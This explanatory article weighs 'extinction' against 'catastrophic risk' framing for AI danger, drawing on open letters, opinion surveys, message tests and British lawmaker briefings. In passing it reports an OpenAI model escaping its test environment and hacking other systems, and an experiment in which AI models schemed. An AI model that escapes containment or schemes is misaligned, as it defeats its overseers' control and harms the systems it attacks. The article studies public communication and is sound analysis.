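# "Extinction" or "Catastrophic Risk": How to Word AI Danger for Policymakers and the Public

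## Two open letters: extinction in 2023, superintelligence in 2025

Anyone who wants a government to act on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide how to describe them. Some campaigners say AI could kill everyone. Others warn of enormous but survivable disasters, or start with harms voters already recognise, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children. Legislators may stop listening if they find talk of extinction absurd, but if they hear only about chatbots, they may think a chatbot law is enough.

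People often use three terms for the larger dangers interchangeably, though they mean different things. *Extinction risk* is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans, for example by releasing a pathogen that nobody survives. *Existential risk* also includes any other permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a world where people live on but AI systems irreversibly hold all the power. The philosopher Émile P. Torres likewise treats extinction as one type of existential catastrophe, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) applies the term to everything from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, to extinction. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of a very large disaster that humanity would survive, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that killed millions. Some laws define it by the number of deaths or the dollar value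 of damage.

The same person may use several of these vocabularies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed a statement about extinction. He has also described his company's main worry as threats to "the lives of millions of people", according to *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI. The words someone chooses for one audience are therefore weak evidence of what they believe.

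Two ideas from public opinion research, framing and salience, help in judging the choice. *Framing* means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress and in what words, which can change how an audience judges it. For example, a campaigner could present the same bill on testing AI models as a defence against extinction or against hackers. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important, and it can be low even among voters who agree with a warning about the issue.

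### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. They included Amodei and the heads of his two main rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and several professors at Chinese institutions also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not.

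The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) introduced its *Statement on AI Risk* with a preamble more than twice as long as the statement itself, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted. The preamble says CAIS wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, which they had found hard, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that many people in the field held such worries privately while believing that only a handful of "doomers" did. A researcher in that position risks looking foolish by speaking up. A public list of eminent names lowers that risk for everyone, since each reader can see the names and knows that colleagues have seen them.

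The shortness was deliberate. Hendrycks said that CAIS had not wanted to push a menu of 30 possible interventions, because a long menu "dilutes the message". Every added clause gives somebody a reason to decline: one scientist thinks the danger lies in engineered viruses, another in machines that escape control, a third favours licences and a fourth distrusts regulators. All of them could accept that the risk deserved priority. The company heads could accept it too, since nothing in the sentence obliged them to stop or slow anything. (Critics drew a less friendly conclusion from the same fact, that extinction talk was company marketing.)

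In March 2023, two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Its signatories warned of "potentially catastrophic effects on society" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, but according to Roose few came from the leading laboratories. Three of those companies' chief executives then signed the one-sentence statement in May, which used the harsher word "extinction" but made no demand. These are only two cases, with different organisers and an eventful spring between them, but they suggest that company heads had less trouble with the word "extinction" than with a moratorium.

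At only 22 words, the sentence doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction, how soon, how probably, or what a government should do about it. A professor of AI argued in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that such wording was bound to cause alarm and that its drafters should have spelled out their concerns. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from technology come from the people who control it. In a passage quoted by the NonZero Newsletter, they objected that "extinction from AI" suggests a machine acting on its own and leaves out people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. The objection has some force, because it is unclear whether the phrase covers a terrorist who uses AI to design a pandemic.

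Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the 2023 statement and then wrote within days, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction". He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had read the statement as a comparison that put AI on the level of pandemics and nuclear war, a risk to take seriously but not to panic about. Headlines about extinction surprised him. A short statement can attract many signatures because people with different beliefs can sign it, but this also makes a signature weak evidence of what the signer believes. It is unknown how many other signatories read the statement as he did.

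The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has since added the disputed word "extinction" to the statement's title. The page was still headed "Statement on AI Risk" in January 2026, but by November 2026 the heading above the same sentence was *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. CAIS had already called the text the "AI Extinction Statement" in its press release on the day it was published. *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), the announcement posted to an online forum that day, also used the name and expressed the hope of widening the range of views that people could respectably debate. A later reviewer of the post reported showing the sentence and selected signatories in nearly every talk to officials and business leaders.

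### What the public made of the comparison

Three days after the statement's release, the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) began a two-day survey of US adults, on 2 and 3 June, about whether they agreed with it. It recruited respondents through Prolific, an online panel whose members volunteer for studies, and kept the 2,407 who passed its attention checks. Because such volunteers are not representative of the country, Rethink Priorities modelled how answers varied with traits such as age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, predicted an answer for each combination of traits, and weighted the predictions by each combination's share of the adult population. It estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, it estimated that 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

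Agreement with the statement was high, but the same poll shows that it was shallow. An estimated 68% of adults worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives, barely down from 71% in April. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support particular policies.

Answers about the likelihood of extinction depended on the form of the question. In an earlier survey that offered verbal options, an estimated 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". When a June survey asked for a percentage chance by 2100, the researchers estimated that half the population would answer 15% or more. The average was 26%, though the most common answer was about 1%. The public is unlikely to have changed its mind that much between the surveys. More likely, many people had no settled view, and the response format partly shaped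 their answers. Anyone quoting a poll figure on AI extinction should include the question.

Rethink Priorities' follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, examined why a quarter of the country disagreed. It asked 1,101 new respondents from the same panel to explain their answers, then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes. A comment could fall under more than one theme. The most common, in 36% of the comments, was that other priorities mattered more, with climate change a frequent example. In 23.4% of the comments, respondents rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and in 21.6% they said AI was not yet a threat. Only 2.9% dismissed the concern as science fiction.

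Only about 80 of the 1,101 people in the follow-up wrote that they did not believe in extinction from AI, and about 120 wrote that something else came first. Many in the larger group objected to the end of the statement, which places AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad," and others said that they were no fans of AI but found the comparison unfair or extreme. Judging by the reasons people gave, the comparison reduced agreement with the statement more than the word "extinction" did.

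The CAIS sentence places AI "alongside" the other risks, which could mean equal to them or merely on the same list. CAIS invited the first reading when its press release headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Rethink Priorities concluded that comparisons with other major threats might provoke backlash, either because people care a great deal about those threats or because they find the comparison unbelievable. But its researchers also thought that without the comparison, readers might take the warning to be about something smaller, such as job losses. Schneier had found the sentence acceptable because of the comparison.

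The comments also suggest that the choice of comparison should depend on the audience. Among disagreeing respondents younger than the median age, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, against 27.8% of the older ones. A speaker who ranks AI above climate change in front of students will probably meet objections. But the age result was exploratory, and the researchers did not weight this sample to match the population. Respondents may also have come up with their reasons after deciding that they disagreed. Above all, nobody in the study saw a version of the sentence without pandemics and nuclear war, so it cannot show how removing them would have changed the responses. The "not yet" comments have aged worst, including one that based its argument on Siri's trouble with dictation.

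### A list of harms and a demand

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, is structured differently from the 2023 letter. It concerns AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which many leading companies say they intend to build. A paragraph of context lists the worries this has raised, starting with economic obsolescence and disempowerment, followed by losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then national security risks, and finally "even potential human extinction". The statement itself mentions none of these harms. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, lasting until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public firmly backs it.

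In 2023, CAIS asked people to agree that AI posed a risk of extinction, but did not specify a remedy. The institute's 2025 letter proposed one, which people could support because of whichever danger concerned them.

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute now lists 134,015 signatures. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; evangelical leaders; a papal adviser on AI; a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Prince Harry. The institute advertised the pairing of Bannon and Rice as a sign that both parties wanted rules for AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter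 on AI safety. The institute's launch release, which its site dates to the following March, names no head of a leading AI company.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes signatories who understood the problem very differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke of a significant chance of human extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Walter Kim, an evangelical leader, wanted "morally informed parameters". Gordon-Levitt might not have signed a statement about extinction alone, and Russell would probably not have campaigned against advertising, but both could sign a statement that listed several concerns.

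Hardin also reports a poll that the institute released the same day. In it, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race, which favors his side.

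### Whether a longer list makes a stronger coalition

The main argument for the list of harms is that each one attracts people who care about it, and they bring members, money and access to politicians whom AI researchers do not know. The institute has kept building coalitions this way. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced a joint statement of principles by conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The organisations behind that statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, along with ControlAI and Pause AI, two groups that campaign on extinction.

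The opposing worry is dilution, which Hendrycks raised about lists of remedies but which applies to lists of harms as well. A legislator who receives six complaints can deal with the easiest one, for example by passing a law on deepfakes, and tell the coalition that it has been heard. Allies who joined for that item may then leave. Brookings illustrates how readily people rank a mixed set of concerns, arguing that more urgent harms should come first while researchers' resources are limited. Some critics go further and say that extinction talk distracts people from present harms. A group that speaks only of extinction gives officials no easy item to pick, but it has fewer allies, and as the CAIS sentence showed, officials can endorse a single claim without doing anything.

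A prohibition is harder to endorse casually, and it drew a different kind of criticism. Mowshowitz (2025) recounts the dispute in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called the statement counterproductive because any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". He thought enforcing it would require a global body with essentially unchecked power. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can establish that they care first and work out plans later. Tegmark pointed out that reformers demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to enforce.

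Ball is right that the coalition has agreed on less than it appears to have. Even the definition of what to ban is unsettled. The statement's page describes AI that outperforms humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch release says "most", a weaker test that would cover more systems. That vagueness is also part of what let Bannon and Rice sign the same statement, just as vagueness about the danger let Schneier sign alongside Hinton. Tegmark's precedent is a fair reply to the charge that this makes the demand worthless, but it does not show whether the teachers, evangelicals and computer scientists would stay united over a draft bill.

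The two letters also cannot show that the wording produced the breadth of signatories in 2025. By that October the public had lived with chatbots for almost three years, and the institute had set out to recruit well beyond the field. The company heads may have stayed away because of the prohibition, regardless of the harms listed in the preamble. The 2025 statement does show that mentioning extinction, at the end of a list, did not keep bishops' advisers, generals and populists from signing.

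CAIS now uses both constructions. In 2023, the same year it put "extinction" in the title of its statement, it agreed to deliver a petition to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels for a group of popular video creators. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks visitors how many scams, deepfakes and undermined elections they will put up with, and warns that AI could be the last thing that ever happens to humanity. The text they sign calls for a global slowdown and does not contain the word "extinction".

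## What message tests and survey experiments on the public found

The two open letters reached different people in different years, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of wording. A message test avoids this problem by showing rival messages to similar people at the same time. Opponents of leading with extinction cite one test in particular. The Seismic Foundation, which researches public opinion on AI, ran it with the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

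### Eighteen messages in competition

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people across the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

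Survey researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or *MaxDiff*. Unlike ratings, it doesn't let respondents give every message high marks. A simple score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. In this test each message appeared about 3,540 times (1,063 people × 15 questions × 4 messages, divided by 18). To use invented counts, if people picked a message about jobs as best 1,240 times and as worst 532 times, its score would be (1,240 − 532) / 3,540, or +0.20. If those counts were reversed, the score would be −0.20, and if people picked at random, it would be near zero.

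Because every question yields one winner and one loser, the scores of the 18 messages average about zero, and some must be negative even if respondents find all of them persuasive. A low score therefore means that a message did worse than the others on the list, not that it put people off.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored very well, and their scores varied least across the three versions. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Respondents tended to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been zero.

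The ranking of the messages varied somewhat by audience. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, and women liked the messages about children more than men did. People aged 25 to 34 favoured messages about inequality. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The paper's abstract overstates the results when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It was worst or second-worst for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

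### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues use three ideas from psychology to explain why messages about existential risk did poorly. First, people push away thoughts of their own death, so they may stop listening to a message about everybody's death. Second, people underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every six months is 16 times larger after two years and about 1,000 times larger after five, but people expect something closer to a straight line, so warnings about fast-improving AI sound far-fetched. Third, people take in information better when it relates to themselves. Parents can picture their child confiding in a chatbot, but they have no similar personal reference point for extinction.

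A 2026 post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, argues that extinction stories make audiences feel powerless. Stories that move people to act usually contain someone to rescue, it argues, but extinction leaves no survivors and no community to protect.

These explanations are plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms apply to AI. Avoidance of death cannot fully explain their results, because messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked above those about inequality, and focus group participants discussing children kept returning to two teenagers who had died by suicide. Self-interest cannot fully explain the results either, since people without children ranked the messages about children second.

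The evidence from trends is weaker still. The 2026 post cites Seismic's finding that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more warnings about extinction. Much else changed in those years, including how many people used chatbots every day, so nobody knows what the figure would have been without the warnings. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the CAIS statement appeared, and searches for "AI suicide" later far exceeded them. But searches follow the news, and a spike may not lead to a lasting campaign.

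### Compelling messages and political action

Seismic and its partners wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. MaxDiff records which message people pick from a list, but not whether it changed their beliefs or whether they later acted. That gap may be a problem, because focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

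In a much larger experiment, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested how a warning about jobs affected real behaviour. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, randomly assigning them to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, or no statement. The pessimistic statement, which warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points.

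The statements did not make people more willing to sign a petition, though, and the optimistic and balanced ones lowered stated willingness by about three points. Almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign, but only around 3% did so on Change.org, which shows that stated intentions are a poor guide to action. The experiment also shows that the theme at the top of the MaxDiff ranking can change what people want from government without getting them to act. It included no message about extinction, so it cannot show whether one would have done better.

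The ranking should also be read with caution because the people who produced it argue for the strategy it supports. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post by a communications practitioner who otherwise relies on the test, describes the work as a single report arguing for one way of mobilising people. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to want the test repeated by someone with no stake in the answer, and with different messages, since three sentences per theme are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction.

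The weapons theme was the closest thing in the test to "catastrophic risk", and it beat existential risk. But the weapons messages mentioned a familiar object and suggested a human culprit, which the phrase "catastrophic risk" does not. The phrase also covers disasters without weapons, such as an AI system bringing down a power grid. The weapons messages may have won because they were concrete. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that world events had also raised the scores of these messages.

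Their case for starting with present harms depends on public anger over a narrow harm leading to broad regulation. Outrage about chatbots and suicide, for example, could produce mandatory testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They concede that it could equally lead only to age limits on chatbots. Any coalition built on a list of harms faces this dilution problem. A message test cannot settle which outcome will follow, because that depends on what legislators do after the public has been persuaded.

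### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Researchers call this claim the *distraction hypothesis*.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were all American, and half of those in the second were British. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how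 likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The table gives the change in the average rating among people who saw the existential headlines. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they also calculated P values adjusted for the number of tests.

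| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
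| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. It rose in the first study, perhaps because a warning about one danger made people warier of AI in general. It fell by 0.42 in the second study, but that drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. "No consistent evidence of distraction" is therefore a safer reading than the flat denial in the paper's title. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

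This is evidence against the hypothesis as a claim about individual readers, at least in the minutes after they see a few headlines. It may not apply to parliaments or newspapers, because a survey respondent can rate every danger highly, while a parliament can hold only so many hearings and a newspaper has one front page. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

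Many critics were concerned with institutions from the start. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the critics' argument that talk of existential risk feeds investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.) They find the evidence for cause and effect lacking. For example, investment in generative AI soared after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply and may also explain the growth in worry about extinction. The claim about institutions remains unproven, though the survey results cannot disprove it. Testing it would require following hearings, budgets or enforcement over several years and estimating what they would have looked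 like without the warnings.

Hoes and Gilardi use both "catastrophic" and "existential" to describe the same set of headlines. Their experiments compare large future dangers with present ones, so the results don't show which of the two terms to choose.

### When people hear more than a headline

Longer texts can move opinion further. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American volunteers packets of articles to read between January and May 2026. The 97 people who read excerpts on catastrophic risks and major social harms shifted their views of AI substantially. The other 718 read neutral explanations. Some of these described AI in human terms, with systems that "think" and "make decisions", and others avoided such language, but the choice of wording had little or no effect. This suggests, only tentatively, that a text's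 argument matters more than its vocabulary, because "extinction" and "catastrophe" differ in meaning far more than the paired phrases in those packets did.

An older and rougher survey found that even arguments can do little to change people's views. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts ran four survey rounds in which about 570 Americans in total each saw one argument that AI is dangerous. It asked them before and after how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered. According to *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 20% of people in the main round raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In the first round, where counterarguments appeared below each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

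AI Impacts included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. This casts doubt on any test that relies on what people call compelling, including MaxDiff. The appeal to expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. One reader suggested this was because the text mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, and many respondents had started with a higher estimate.

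*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most direct argument that AI threatens human extinction. It contends that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Soares presented this argument at Harvard on 11 March 2026 in a talk of about 13 minutes, followed by a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after.

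Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people present. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Newcomers shifted most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

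A blunt warning of extinction did not drive this audience away, but these people had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title. The average attendee already put the danger at about even odds. The study had no control group that heard a different talk, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also an author of the study. It doesn't show how people who had not chosen to attend would respond to the same talk.

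Focus groups in July and August 2026 came closer to testing an unconvinced audience. The research firm Engagious played scripts to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened. In the first round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this argument was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

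In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed speculative to them in the first round now seemed plausible. Engagious recommends a script that starts with present harms, describes this incident, only then raises catastrophe, and ends with specific regulations.

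The tests do not show that this order is necessary, because Engagious reports no comparison with a script that opened with the incident or with catastrophe. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction. Still, the result complicates the lesson many people draw from the MaxDiff ranking, because a message about a large future danger may rank below other single-sentence messages and still persuade people once they have heard about something that actually happened. In the first round, participants also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk.

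### The missing comparison

None of these studies changes only the word. The debate needs an experiment that gives randomly assigned groups the same warning about AI, with "extinction" in one version and "catastrophe" in the other. No such experiment appears to have been published in 2026 or earlier.

The closest available test is Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* (2024). In one of its pilot studies, about 2,100 US adults rated how much they liked the names of various causes, their descriptions, or both together. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had identical descriptions, covering pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. When people saw only the names, "global catastrophic risk reduction" was relatively popular, while the related term "existential security" was rather unpopular. People liked nearly all the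 terms once they saw a description. An unpopular name may therefore do less harm when a campaigner has time to explain it than when there is only room for a headline.

A companion study of about 1,400 adults did use the word "extinction". One version described work on AI risk as ensuring safety through research and regulation, and another as preventing threats that could cause human extinction. More controversial descriptions generally did worse across the study's eight causes, but the gap varied widely. For pandemics it was negligible, even though the more controversial description mentioned the destruction of humanity. The two AI descriptions also differed in more than the word "extinction", since only the milder one mentioned regulation, and Rethink Priorities said larger studies would be needed to tell whether the word itself put people off. Both studies asked how much people liked a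 cause, not how worried they were or what they wanted done.

Researchers could easily run a proper test by replacing "extinction" with "catastrophe" in the CAIS sentence for half the respondents. They could ask everyone whether they agree with the sentence, support a particular bill and would write to a legislator, and give them a real chance to send the letter. If agreement were near 60%, the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points would require about 4,200 people in each group, fewer in total than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

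## Two approaches to legislators: British briefings on extinction, a Californian law on catastrophic risk

Unlike survey respondents, legislators who endorse a warning do so by name and may have to defend it to constituents and reporters. Campaigners have tried both terms with them. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI briefed politicians on extinction, while in California, state senator Scott Wiener wrote a law about catastrophic risk.

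### Forty-five minutes with a parliamentarian

ControlAI began contacting British politicians in late 2024, mostly without introductions. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, one of ControlAI's policy advisers, describes meetings up to May 2025 with members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80–85% of these lawmakers knew AI mainly from occasional use of a chatbot, and few had staff with time to research it.

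An adviser who opens with "AI poses an extinction risk" will probably be asked "How so?" and must then prove the claim without a scientist's standing. García Martínez instead quoted the CAIS statement and handed over the list of signatories. Parliamentarians scanned the names, and some remarked that even Bill Gates had signed. She explained the reasons for concern only after that. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they grow AI systems from data and cannot tell by inspecting a system why it behaves as it does. She cited an experiment in which AI models schemed, and pointed out that makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft have to demonstrate safety first. At the end she asked for a public signature.

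When a briefing opens with the list, a doubtful listener has to explain why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are wrong, which is harder than doubting a campaigner. Politicians can also point to the same names if anyone asks why they signed. That may be why expert authority seemed to work with them, although it was the least effective argument when AI Impacts tried to raise ordinary Americans' estimates of the risk.

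Relying on other people's authority has weaknesses. Some parliamentarians objected that technology executives were talking up their products to attract investment. García Martínez replied that independent scientists had issued the same warning, and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out. Audiences can also mistake experts' endorsement of one sentence for support of the whole campaign. California Insider had to correct an article that said Hinton and Bengio backed ControlAI's campaign, when they had only signed the CAIS statement.

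### What the signatures add up to

About one in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement, although people had warned the group that none would accept such strong wording. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatories, according to an assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125".

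The assessment reports more than 160 meetings and a conversion rate of 48.5%. The rate excludes politicians who already supported the campaign before meeting ControlAI and those who signed by email without a meeting, so briefings do not account for all 125 signatures. If each of 160 meetings had involved one undecided politician, the rate would imply about 78 signatures, leaving nearly 50 that came some other way.

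The rate is also weak evidence about politicians in general. Those counted had chosen to attend a 45-minute briefing on AI risk, and ControlAI had at first sought out people with an interest in AI. The rise from one in three to nearly one in two may reflect better briefings, but each new signatory also made signing safer for the next, and AI was advancing quickly.

The assessment compares the campaign's speed with that of eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top. The comparison has obvious problems, some of which the assessment acknowledges. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The figures also show that the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, recruited MPs faster, with 87 in about 12 months compared with ControlAI's roughly 46 in 16. But the People's Pledge had a famous cause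 and a sympathetic press, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for a team of about three advisers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "extinction", because ControlAI never briefed a comparable group about "catastrophe".

### The text they signed

ControlAI's four-sentence *Campaign Statement* says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine, then says, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It ends by asking the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

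Extinction appears only in the first sentence, which reports what other people have said and is true whatever the signatory believes about AI. The danger that signatories themselves assert, in the third sentence, is to national security, which an AI system could badly compromise while leaving almost everyone alive. A signature is therefore weaker than a personal claim that AI may kill everyone. It still means something, since a politician who found the experts ridiculous would be unlikely to sign a text that opens by citing them.

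The statement also leaves out the CAIS sentence's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which had put off many of Rethink Priorities' respondents. ControlAI's German campaign statement makes the comparison stronger, saying that experts have warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", where CAIS had written only "alongside".

ControlAI describes its supporters' position more strongly in some places than in others. Its page on its UK work says that over 100 lawmakers support a campaign "on preventing extinction risk from AI". Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), describes a coalition "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat", which is closer to what the lawmakers signed.

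The signatories also differ in how they describe the danger. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has described himself as part of a coalition that recognises a "global and national security threat". Des Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, goes further and writes that superintelligence "could extinguish humanity". Ben Lake, who in November 2026 led the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber, appealed to someone else's authority, much as ControlAI does. Davies (2026) reports in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that, before the debate, Lake cited a former Anthropic engineer's warning of an existential threat. Some signatories clearly fear extinction, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many.

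### From extinction to emergencies

In March 2026 Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. ControlAI had helped to draft the amendment. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed regulations letting a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important computer network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that it posed a "catastrophic risk".

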